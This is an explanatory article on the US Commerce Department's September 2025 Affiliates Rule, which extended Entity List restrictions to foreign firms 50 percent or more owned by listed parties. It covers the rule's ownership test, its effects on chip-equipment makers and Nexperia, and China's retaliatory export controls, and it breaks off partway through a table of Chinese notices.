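# The US Affiliates Rule of September 2025: Entity List restrictions on firms 50 percent or more owned by listed parties

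## The Entity List before September 2025 and the subsidiaries it missed

The Affiliates Rule is a US export-control regulation of 29 September 2025. It extended US restrictions on certain named foreign companies to any foreign firm in which those companies own 50 percent or more. The rule was in force for six weeks and became one of China's main grievances in a trade confrontation with Washington. The US government suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, and in November 2026 extended the suspension through 10 January 2027.

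The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), issued the Affiliates Rule. The EAR govern exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Many of these controls depend on the item and its destination country, while the Entity List, the main list to which the Affiliates Rule applies, restricts exports based on who is receiving them.

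### How a company gets onto the list, and what follows

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign parties that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016). The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. By mid-2025 the list held 3,396 parties, according to Kharon (2025), a firm that sells ownership data to compliance departments.

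The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides which parties go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. To list a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has been involved in harmful activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Adding a party takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal. A listed company may petition for removal, but the restrictions stay in place while it waits.

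Anyone who wants to send an item subject to the EAR to a company on the Entity List must first get a license, and BIS most commonly reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, a middleman, the recipient or the final user. Many listings cover every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that would otherwise ship without a license, though some are narrower. For certain companies, BIS also applies a foreign direct product rule, which extends the requirement to goods made abroad with US technology. A listing does not outlaw all business with the company. Bank transfers to it, for example, remain lawful unless they are connected to an illegal export.

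### The legally distinct standard

Before September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied only to the legal entity that was listed. This included its branches and operating divisions, even those trading under another name, because they are legally part of the company. Separately incorporated subsidiaries, parent companies and sister companies are distinct legal persons, so the restrictions applied to them only if BIS listed them too. BIS called this the legally distinct standard.

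Even for branches, coverage depended on location. In the preamble to the Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS described the old standard as reaching related businesses in the same country as the listed company. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*, relays BIS's example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which generally fell outside the license requirement.

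Before the Affiliates Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in guidance that any company acting as an agent or shell for a listed party was probably breaking the law. It encouraged exporters to check that goods sold to an affiliate would not end up with the listed company. But an exporter who found that the affiliate was a separate company, and saw no sign that it would pass the goods on, could ship without the license that a sale to the parent would have required. The government then had to prove any later transfer to the parent.

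The Chinese chip designer Biren is an example of this. On 17 October 2023 BIS listed 13 Chinese companies for developing advanced computing chips that could be used for artificial intelligence in weapons and surveillance. Seven of the names in its *Entity List Additions* (2023) contain the word Biren. All 13 companies faced a license requirement for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Kharon then found two Biren subsidiaries formed after the listing, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology. Both had registered to design chips, and Shanghai Biren had also registered to import and export technology. A year and a half later neither faced any US restriction.

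Kharon did not show that either firm had bought US technology for its parent, only that both were free to buy it. The same caution applies to its second example, a wholly owned subsidiary that the AI developer Zhipu set up about five weeks after being added to the Entity List, with the equivalent of $63 million in paid-in capital. A growing company has ordinary reasons to open subsidiaries. But the motive hardly mattered for enforcement, because the subsidiary was in the same line of business as Zhipu and could buy technology that Zhipu could not.

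BIS added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and ten of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in December 2020, and two more subsidiaries in 2024. The Wire China reported that several of SMIC's biggest subsidiaries were still unlisted in 2025. SMIC had incorporated two of them, with combined registered capital of $10.5 billion, after the 2020 listing, and a third, with $5 billion, days before it.

### Listing affiliates one by one

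BIS's remedy was to name the subsidiaries too. It went furthest in May 2019, when it listed the telecommunications company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 destinations, from Belgium to Vietnam. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS cited the affiliates' relationship with Huawei and said it believed Huawei would otherwise use them to evade the restrictions. It did not set out separate misconduct for each affiliate, so its reasoning was close to that of an ownership rule.

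Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. In August 2020, the Commerce Department (2020) announced another 38 in 21 countries, many of them local units of Huawei's cloud business. This brought the total to 152, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Confirms Expiration of Temporary General License for Huawei Transactions* (2020). The Wire China found that many of Huawei's overseas subsidiaries were still unlisted five years later.

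Listing subsidiaries individually was slow and incomplete. BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese server and cloud company, in March 2023. It added six Inspur subsidiaries only in March 2025, citing in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) their part in building supercomputers for military use. For two years, suppliers could treat those subsidiaries as unlisted companies. In the preamble to the Affiliates Rule, BIS conceded that it had spent "substantial efforts" on such follow-up listings and that a listed company could always create another firm.

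The Inspur case also shows the limits of an ownership threshold. Inspur Group owned only about a third of Inspur Electronic Information, the most prominent of the six, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game*. If that figure is right, a 50 percent test applied to the group's stake alone would not have covered the company, and BIS would still have had to list it by name.

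### Why sanctions had a 50 percent rule and export controls did not

The Treasury Department had dealt with the same problem years earlier. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs US financial sanctions and keeps a list of people and companies whose assets are frozen, or "blocked". Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is also blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if it is not listed.

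OFAC's 50 percent rule grew out of the wording of sanctions orders, which block a person's "property and interests in property". OFAC defines such interests very broadly. White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance* recounts that in February 2008 OFAC issued guidance that a blocked person has an interest in any entity in which that person owns 50 percent or more. If everything such an entity owns counts as property in which a blocked person has an interest, then dealing with the entity means dealing in blocked property.

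Until 2014, OFAC informally advised that a firm was not blocked unless a single blocked person owned at least half of it. A firm owned 30 percent by one blocked person and 25 percent by another was therefore not blocked. OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) reversed this by adding the stakes of all blocked owners together, so the same firm is now blocked because their combined stake is 55 percent.

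An Entity List designation did not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. It did not freeze property, but required a license for transactions involving a named party, regardless of who owned that party. The review committee also needed specific facts about a risk before it could restrict anyone. The Huawei listings show that it was willing to treat a corporate relationship as such a fact, but it still had to list each affiliate by name. BIS could have changed this by regulation, but for years it chose not to.

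### The argument over a "simple fix"

In December 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released a highly critical review of BIS (*McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, 2023). According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker*, the review called for every listing to cover the company's entire corporate network, and for BIS to adopt the Treasury's OFAC rule "at the very least".

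The idea of an ownership rule reached the administration through Landon Heid, a former aide to the House Select Committee on China whom President Trump nominated to run export administration at Commerce. At his Senate hearing on 10 April 2025, a senator asked about reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Heid answered that sanctions had solved the subsidiary problem decades ago. Under export controls, he said, a company could still tell Commerce: "That's my Malaysian entity. You didn't put it on the Entity List". He called an ownership rule "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List*, 2025).

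Matthew Axelrod, who had led export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, agreed that the gap was a problem but was less sure that an ownership rule was the right fix. He told a Kharon webinar in May 2025 that enforcement staff were frustrated because a listed company could easily set up a new subsidiary, and that BIS had debated an ownership rule internally for some time. He gave little weight to the complaint that exporters could not handle the screening, since they already had to do it for OFAC. Export Compliance Daily's *50% Rule Could Make Entity List Additions More Difficult* (2025) gives the fullest account of the doubts he did have.

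One doubt was that the rule would overreach. If a conglomerate has one division that makes sensitive technology and another that makes harmless goods, a listing aimed at the first might restrict the second as well. The other doubt concerned the committee. If each listing had a wider effect, the Pentagon or another department would have more reason to object, perhaps because it relied on some part of the company. Axelrod thought it could become "harder for BIS to put companies on the Entity List", so that a rule meant to widen the list's reach might also reduce the number of new listings. This objection is more serious because it bears on whether the rule would achieve its purpose, but it was a forecast, and nobody had evidence either way.

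Industry worried about how many companies the change would cover. The Wire China warned that it might cover tens of thousands, and cited two private schools that SMIC owns in Beijing and Shanghai as examples of what a test based purely on ownership could catch. The number would depend heavily on how Commerce counted indirect and combined stakes. Thea Kendler, who had run export administration at BIS under Biden, told the publication that the government was shifting work onto companies that were not ready for it. Her point is compatible with Axelrod's, because large exporters and banks already paid for ownership screening, while a smaller supplier might only have been checking names against a government list.

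By summer, the main question was when BIS would make the change. Tim Mooney, a BIS official, said publicly that the agency was "definitely looking at" it. In *New BIS 50% Rule Will Significantly Impact US Businesses*, the law firm Steptoe expected an interim final rule, which can take effect immediately, with public comments invited afterwards.

### The listings of 12 September 2025

BIS continued to list companies by name. On 12 September 2025, two days before US and Chinese officials opened trade talks in Madrid, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entries. Of these, 23 were under China, three under Turkey, two under the United Arab Emirates and one each under India, Iran, Singapore and Taiwan. The entries cover 29 organizations, because two companies appear under more than one destination. The entries outside China mostly concerned the diversion of US goods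 to Russia or Iran.

| Entries under China | Number | Reason BIS gave |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and six companies named with it | 7 | Acquiring US items to support military modernization; supplying China's military and security services |
| NetForward electronics companies | 4 | Risk of evading controls and diverting goods to listed parties |
| GMC Semiconductor and Jicun Semiconductor | 2 | Acquiring US chipmaking equipment for two listed SMIC companies without a license |
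| Supply-chain and logistics firms | 3 | Diverting goods to sanctioned parties, including Iran's military |
| Biotechnology firms | 3 | Risk of diverting US items to a military medical academy |
| Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2 | Military space and quantum work (one); links to suppliers of the high-altitude balloon program (the other) |
| Engineering software firms | 2 | Developing software for military-industrial customers |

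Thirteen of the 23 Chinese entries (the first three rows of the table) were chip or electronics companies. BIS singled out Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology for their part in producing high-performance chips, including AI chips, and applied a foreign direct product rule to both. It also accused Shanghai Fudan of supplying technology to Russian military users.

In the Fudan and NetForward entries, BIS named related companies city by city, as it had for Huawei. BIS accused GMC and Jicun of buying equipment on behalf of SMIC companies but did not allege that SMIC owned them. If SMIC held no stake in them, no ownership rule would have covered them.

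## What the rule said and how many firms it covered

BIS put the Affiliates Rule into effect on 29 September 2025, seventeen days after those listings. Jeffrey Kessler, the agency's head, said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that loopholes had for too long allowed "exports that undermine American national security".

The Affiliates Rule applied to the Entity List, the MEU List, which is a shorter list of foreign military end users, and people and companies that the Treasury has blocked under certain sanctions programs. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents the US chip industry, put the number of parties at more than 3,000 on the Entity List, about 400 on the MEU List and more than 13,000 in the blocked group. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, as Steptoe had expected, and took comments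 until 29 October. It asked, among other things, whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent.

### The ownership test, step by step

An exporter checks whether any owners of the foreign company it is dealing with are listed. One listed party with half the shares is enough for the rule to apply. Sayari's *BIS50*, a set of case studies from a firm that sells ownership data, gives the example of Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador. An Ecuadorian firm owns 49 percent of it, and China's Fiberhome, which BIS listed in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang, owns the other 51 percent. Latamfiberhome therefore became a covered affiliate, meaning a company that is on no list but that the rule restricts because of its owners. Sayari says the company shows no surface sign of foreign ownership, although its name includes "fiberhome", the name of its Chinese parent.

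If no single listed party owns half of a firm, the exporter adds together the stakes of all listed parties. In an example the Bureau of Industry and Security included in the rule, companies A and B are both on the Entity List, and A owns 35 percent of company C while B owns 15 percent. Together they own exactly 50 percent, so C is a covered affiliate even if A and B have no connection to each other.

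The restrictions pass down the chain of ownership. In the same example, C owns 50 percent of company D. Because C is restricted, its whole stake in D counts, and D becomes a covered affiliate too. The exporter checks at each level whether restricted companies own at least half of the next company down, and does not multiply percentages. D is therefore covered even though A and B's economic share in it is only 25 percent (half of their combined 50 percent in C). If D owned half of another company, that company would also be covered, although A and B's economic share in it would be only 12.5 percent.

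The rule also adds together stakes held by parties on different lists. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) describes a company in which an Entity List party holds 20 percent, an MEU List party 20 percent and a sanctioned person 10 percent. The total is 50 percent, so the Affiliates Rule covers the company. OFAC's rule would not, because it counts only the sanctioned person's 10 percent.

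### A case that BIS left open

Checking each level of ownership separately can also leave a company unrestricted. Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives an example from OFAC practice in which only company A is listed. A owns 49 percent of B and 40 percent of C, and B owns the other 60 percent of C. A's economic share of C is 69.4 percent, made up of its direct 40 percent and 29.4 percent through B (49 percent of 60 percent). But A owns less than half of B, so B is unrestricted and its stake in C does not count. Only A's direct 40 percent counts, which is below the 50 percent threshold, so C is unrestricted too.

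This result depends on the meaning of "indirectly". OFAC defines indirect ownership as ownership through companies in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, so A's interest through B does not count as indirect ownership. BIS used the same word in the Affiliates Rule without defining it.

BIS has not confirmed that C would escape the restrictions. Its example of company D settles how restrictions pass down a chain, but does not cover a stake held through an unrestricted company. Davis Polk found that BIS's published answers to common questions did not repeat OFAC's guidance on this. The firm still thought BIS would probably read the rule the same way, because BIS had written that it was adopting the rule OFAC already used. In another law firm's note, JD Supra's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*, exporters also calculate ownership separately at each level. This reading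 is probably right, but an exporter that shipped to C without a license would have been relying on lawyers' inference.

Industry was confused about how to add up indirect stakes. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, gave an example in its comment to BIS. One listed party owns 30 percent of a company, and a second firm, half owned by another listed party, owns 25 percent. The council halved the second stake to 12.5 percent and concluded that the total, 42.5 percent, was under the threshold. By the logic of BIS's company D example, the full 25 percent counts and the total is 55 percent. The council asked BIS to publish a method for the calculation.

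### Whose restrictions apply

License terms differ among listed parties. In BIS's first example, A needs a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS presumes it will deny the application. B needs a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, the catalog of goods that the EAR control by type, and BIS reviews its applications case by case. Company C takes on A's terms because the strictest terms among its owners always apply. C would still face A's terms if the stakes were reversed, with A holding 15 percent and B holding 35 percent.

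Troutman Pepper Locke's *Dissecting the Nuances of BIS's New Affiliates Rule* (2025) points out that once listed parties together own at least 50 percent of a company, even a very small listed shareholder's restrictions can apply to the whole company if they are the strictest. A license exception that BIS allows for one listed owner also covers that owner's affiliates, unless they have another listed owner that does not qualify for it.

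If a company's listed owners were subject to different foreign direct product rules, BIS applied all of those rules to the company. In BIS's second example, one listed company is subject to a rule aimed at Russian and Belarusian military users, and another is subject to a different foreign direct product rule. The first owns 35 percent of a third company and the second owns 15 percent, so an exporter selling to the third company must check foreign-made goods against both rules. A minority shareholding could therefore subject sales from a factory outside the United States to a customer outside the United States to US licensing. The US-China Business Council wanted BIS to apply these rules only where the owner subject to them held a controlling stake.

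### What exporters had to find out

BIS enforces the rule under strict liability. An exporter that sells to a covered affiliate without the required license breaks the rule even if it does not know who owns the customer, though BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty.

BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its guidance for exporters. It applies when an exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a listed party owns part of a customer. The exporter must then find out how much. If it cannot, then before shipping it must get whatever license the listed owner's terms would require, or find an exception. The application must name the listed owners and explain how the exporter tried to trace their stakes. If BIS finds that the customer is not covered, it returns the application with a note that no license is necessary. Troutman Pepper Locke saw this as a way to get an official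 ruling on ownership, but said BIS's licensing backlog made it impractical in many cases.

The rule's test is ownership, not control. The US-China Business Council objected that it would cover a joint venture in which two unrelated listed parties each held 30 percent, even if neither controlled it, but not a company that a listed party controlled through a 49 percent stake and special voting rights. For the second kind of company, BIS told exporters to treat "significant minority ownership" by a listed party, or shared board members, as a red flag that calls for more checks. BIS did not say how large a minority stake counted as significant, and the Semiconductor Industry Association asked it to specify.

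These checks were harder than searching a list of names. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that the government's free Consolidated Screening List, which many smaller exporters relied on, would no longer show every restricted company, and it referred exporters to commercial vendors. But the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that vendors use different data and can disagree about who owns a company, and that their tools were unlikely to add up the stakes of several listed owners. An exporter could therefore be liable even if a paid screening service had found no problem.

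Hospitals got no special treatment, according to ArentFox Schiff, which read BIS's answers as aimed at military hospitals whose owners are on the MEU List. The US-China Business Council said outsiders cannot determine who owns many Chinese civilian hospitals with military designations. Under Red Flag 29, a supplier that knew such a hospital had a listed owner, but could not determine the size of the owner's stake, might need a license to sell it basic reagents.

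### Branches abroad, and what BIS left out

The rule also extended the restrictions on listed companies to their operations worldwide. The Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company, for example, now faced the same restrictions as its head office. BIS noted that only three Entity List parties had previously been subject to a worldwide requirement. From 29 September, it applied to every party on the list. ArentFox Schiff could find this change only in the explanatory material that BIS published with the rule, and asked readers to point out where it appeared in the regulations.

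BIS left several groups out:

- **US companies.** The rule applies only to foreign affiliates, so a company in the United States is not covered even if a listed party owns all of it. OFAC's rule has no such limit.
- **Owners known only by address.** The Entity List includes some bare addresses, often those of corporate-services firms linked to diversion. A company is not covered merely because its owner operates from one of them.
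- **Parent companies.** Restrictions pass down from a listed party to the firms it owns. For a listed party's parent, BIS advised caution and further checks.
- **Other US lists.** Affiliates of parties that appear only on BIS's Unverified List or Denied Persons List, or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, are outside the rule. So are affiliates of people whom the Treasury blocked under sanctions programs that the rule does not cite.
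- **Unlisted military end users.** Exporters must already identify these for themselves, but the rule does not extend to the firms they own.

BIS explained some of these choices. A company goes on the Unverified List because BIS could not complete a check on how it used US goods, and BIS reasoned that the same might not be true of the company's subsidiaries. Denial orders, which bar named parties from US exports, already have their own procedure for adding related persons.

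### The temporary license and requests for exclusion

A temporary general license let some trade with covered affiliates continue without individual licenses. It applied to shipments to or within a group of allied and partner countries. Almost everywhere else, it applied only if the covered affiliate was a joint venture with a company based in the United States or one of those countries, and listed parties owned less than half of that company. The license did not cover a US supplier's sales to an ordinary subsidiary of a listed company in China, and Troutman Pepper Locke thought the vast majority of companies could not fully rely on it.

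The license was due to expire on 1 December 2025. Accounts of the expiry date differ because the published rule also gives 28 November in its introductory summary of dates, where the Bureau of Industry and Security had left a placeholder for 60 days after filing. The regulation itself gives 1 December, and Davis Polk presumed that this date would control. The suspension came before either date. A separate clause allowed goods already in transit on 29 September to enter without a new license if they arrived by 29 October.

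A covered affiliate could also ask to be excluded by requesting a change to its listed owner's entry. The End-User Review Committee could agree if it found no significant risk that the affiliate would divert goods to that owner. The committee could exempt one affiliate or all of a listed party's affiliates by its usual unanimous vote. Gibson Dunn said that banks, exporters and freight forwarders might avoid such companies anyway.

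### How many firms

The most widely used figure comes from WireScreen (2025), which sells data on Chinese companies. Using ownership records as of 18 October 2025, it counted about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List and more than 20,000 Chinese firms affected by the Affiliates Rule, a more than fifteenfold increase.

The total of 20,000 includes firms that have closed or lost their registration, which cannot buy anything. WireScreen found that only about a third of Entity List companies had at least one active subsidiary above the 50 percent threshold. If that share holds for the 1,300 Chinese parties, about 430 of them have active covered affiliates, and they would need an average of 46 each for all 20,000 to be in business. Large state groups may well have that many, but WireScreen did not publish the number of active firms. The 20,000 also include affiliates of parties on the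 other lists that the rule covers, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 1,300.

Other vendors gave vaguer estimates. Kharon estimated before the rule came out that a 50 percent test would add "many thousands" of companies in nearly 100 jurisdictions, most of them in Russia and China. Its analysis included subsidiaries in the United States, which BIS left out of the rule. Sayari wrote of "tens of thousands" of companies worldwide on one page and "thousands" on another. All three firms had a commercial interest in a large number because they sell the screening that the rule made necessary.

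The Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate of "thousands – and possibly tens of thousands" of firms worldwide is the closest to an independent one. But the association gave no method, and it had reason to stress the rule's reach because it was asking BIS to delay the rule. The US-China Business Council repeated the figure of more than 20,000 Chinese firms without giving a source. Only WireScreen stated its method, and its count is better read as one of company records than of potential customers. The rule probably covered thousands of working companies, but it is unproven that it covered 20,000 in China.

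### Why BIS expected only 245 applications

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forecast that the rule would bring in 245 more license applications a year, or about one for every 80 firms in WireScreen's total. BIS broke the forecast down by provision, but the parts do not quite add up to 245.

| Change | Extra license applications a year |
|---|---|
| Ownership test for the Entity List | 170 |
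| Ownership test for sanctioned persons | 55 |
| Ownership test for the MEU List | 30 |
| Foreign direct product rules | 5 |
| Temporary general license (first year only) | −10 |
| Sum of the parts | 250 |
| Total that BIS stated | 245 |

The forecast of license applications and the count of covered firms can both be right. Exporters apply when they have a particular sale in mind, and many covered affiliates are defunct or buy nothing from the United States. Others have listed owners whose terms require a license only for certain items. Troutman Pepper Locke also disputed BIS's claim that the old system had "completely excluded" unlisted affiliates. Its own clients had faced investigations for dealing with such firms, so some exporters were presumably already avoiding them.

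The presumption of denial matters more because an exporter that expects a refusal has little reason to apply. The US-China Business Council said companies were pausing or ending business instead. Abandoned sales produce no applications, so a forecast of few applications is consistent with a large loss of trade.

BIS's estimate of the paperwork has the same weakness. BIS also expected 35 requests for exclusion a year. At its standard rates of about half an hour for a license application and 15 hours for an exclusion request, applicants would spend roughly 645 hours a year filling in forms under the whole rule. That total leaves out the work of tracing the owners of every foreign customer, which BIS acknowledged "may take more time and compliance resources" but did not estimate. The Semiconductor Industry Association expected a substantial increase in applications at an agency where its members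 already had licenses worth billions of dollars pending. BIS had little chance to test its forecast, because by 6 October a lapse in government funding had halted most of its licensing.

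## Six weeks in force: effects and China's retaliation

Applied Materials' *Form 8-K* (2025), filed on 2 October, gave the first public estimate of what the Affiliates Rule would cost a supplier. The US maker of chipmaking equipment expected to lose about $110 million of revenue in the quarter then under way and about $600 million in its 2026 fiscal year, because it would now need licenses to send some products, parts and services to "specific China-based customers". It did not name them, but the likely candidates are unlisted subsidiaries of listed chipmakers, such as those SMIC set up after it was added to the Entity List.

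Lam Research, a competitor, gave similar figures on 22 October. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, expected the rule to cost about $200 million in the December quarter and about $600 million in calendar 2026, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025).

These sums were small relative to each company's sales. Applied's revenue for fiscal 2025 was $28.4 billion, according to Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), so $600 million is about 2 percent of it. The same amount is about 3 percent of Lam's annual revenue at its latest quarterly pace. But together the two companies expected to lose roughly $1.5 billion by the end of 2026.

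The estimates were forecasts that assumed the rule would stay in force, but it lasted six weeks. Lam Research's chief financial officer, Doug Bettinger, later said that China's share of revenue fell from 43 percent in the September quarter to 35 percent in the December quarter. MarketBeat reports that he attributed the fall to changes in the affiliate rule and their effect on shipment timing. However, Lam Research's *Form 10-Q* (2025) shows that China's share had also been 35 percent in the June quarter. The fall is weak evidence of lasting damage because the September figure was unusually high.

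### Nexperia before the rule

The best-known company hurt by the rule was Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, which makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics firms use in large numbers. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List on 2 December 2024, as Baker McKenzie recounts. Under the legally distinct standard, that listing did not extend to Nexperia.

US officials were already warning the Dutch government that this could change. DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025) quotes minutes of a meeting on 12 June 2025, which a Dutch court later cited in a ruling. A State Department bureau told Dutch officials it was a problem that Nexperia's Chinese owner, Zhang Xuezheng, was still chief executive. "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced," the Americans said. They also wanted more separation between Nexperia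 and Wingtech, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025).

Nexperia became a covered affiliate on 29 September. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025), the company said it had prepared to keep operating through the rule's 60-day grace period. This grace period was a temporary license that did little for shipments to China.

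### The Dutch order and the Chinese export block

The next day, 30 September, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) adds that the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply. Ordinary production could continue.

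On 1 October, several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, to open an inquiry. The chamber suspended Zhang the following day. In further rulings that month it appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and moved all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator, as Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* describes.

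On 4 October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) barred Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain components. The Dutch order was still not public. Karremans told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) that he had kept it confidential as commercially sensitive and confirmed it only on 12 October, after others had disclosed it.

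The block was effective because Nexperia finished many of its chips in China. Its European factories produce silicon wafers, which plants elsewhere cut into chips, package and test. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan in southern China handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments, the head of its Chinese unit says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The parts were cheap, but carmakers could not replace them quickly because they must test and approve each substitute. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October. Around the same time, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the local unit was not paying as agreed. After that, lifting the Chinese block could not restore supply by itself.

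### What the rule caused and what the Dutch said moved them

The Dutch government has never given the Affiliates Rule as its reason for the order. Its first statement cited "serious governance shortcomings". In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), published on 19 November, the government accused the chief executive of improperly moving product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament in a letter the same day, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that the entity belonged to Zhang and was outside the Nexperia group. Taylor Wessing describes wafer orders that went to Zhang's company WSS.

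The court gave separate grounds, including conflicts of interest and broken commitments to the Dutch government. The government said it was not involved in suspending Zhang or moving the shares.

There is still reason to think the rule mattered. The order came one day after the rule. According to a government timeline that the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, published in December 2025, the Netherlands told Washington about the order almost immediately "in connection with the Affiliates Rule", which would affect Nexperia. The Dutch government also says it worked from the first day to get the company exempted. It had known since June that the Americans expected Zhang to leave.

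But the alleged transfers would have been a reason to act even if BIS had not changed its rule, and Washington wanted Zhang removed, which the order did not itself do. The dispute also outlasted the rule by more than a year. The record supports at most the conclusion that the rule made it more damaging to leave Zhang in charge and may have hurried a decision the Dutch had other reasons to make.

The rule's part in the carmakers' chip shortage was even more indirect. Nexperia's chips stopped reaching carmakers because of MOFCOM's export block, imposed four days after the Dutch order, not because of US licensing. The halt in wafer deliveries then prolonged the shortage. Karremans later told parliament, in answers that the Tweede Kamer published, that the ministry had considered various scenarios and drafted the order so that it would not affect normal production and exports. That was true of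 the order's terms, but his answer did not address how China might respond.

### Nexperia since November 2025

Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025, calling China's steps to restore supply a show of goodwill. The court case continued, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* lists doubts about how the company handled a conflict of interest as the first ground.

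By then Nexperia had in practice split in two. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and removed them from its accounts from 1 October. This led to one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, while revenue was almost unchanged from the year before at $2.04 billion. In September 2026 the Chinese unit said it had gradually rebuilt its own supply chain and resumed work at Dongguan.

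The Nexperia dispute remained unsettled in November 2026. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, nevertheless told Reuters that the company's two halves could still reunite (TechNode, 2026, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*). Days later, Wingtech disclosed that the Enterprise Chamber had put new limits on its dealings with Nexperia. Wingtech's shares had by then lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026 (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

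The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, but the officials deny any plan to divide it (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). A majority sale could also matter for US export controls, because Nexperia will be a covered affiliate again if the Affiliates Rule returns while Wingtech is still listed and owns at least half of Nexperia.

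### The October listings and Arrow

BIS kept adding companies to the Entity List while the rule was in force. On 8 October it listed more than a dozen Chinese companies that it accused of helping to supply American electronic parts found in drones used by Iran-backed groups. One was Arrow China Electronics Trading, a subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, a large US distributor of electronic components. The Affiliates Rule did not extend the restriction up to the US parent.

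BIS let Arrow resume normal business about ten days after the company raised the matter, and removed the subsidiary from the list on 10 November, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025), a report on the rule's suspension. BIS also deleted six names connected with Arrow that it had entered as aliases of Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd., which stayed on the list. Caixin says that company is unrelated to Arrow despite its name. Removal within five weeks was fast for a process that needs a unanimous vote. The confusion over names was awkward for BIS because it had just told exporters to trace the owners of every foreign customer.

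### China's notices of 9 October

MOFCOM had condemned the Affiliates Rule about an hour after BIS issued it. In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact*, its spokesperson called the move "extremely egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies.

On 9 October, the day after BIS listed Arrow's subsidiary, MOFCOM published six export-control notices, four of them jointly with China's customs administration.

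| Notice | What it controlled | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| No. 55 | Synthetic diamond and other superhard materials, used in cutting and grinding | 8 November |
| No. 56 | Equipment and supplies for processing rare earths | 8 November |
| No. 57 | Five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium | 8 November |
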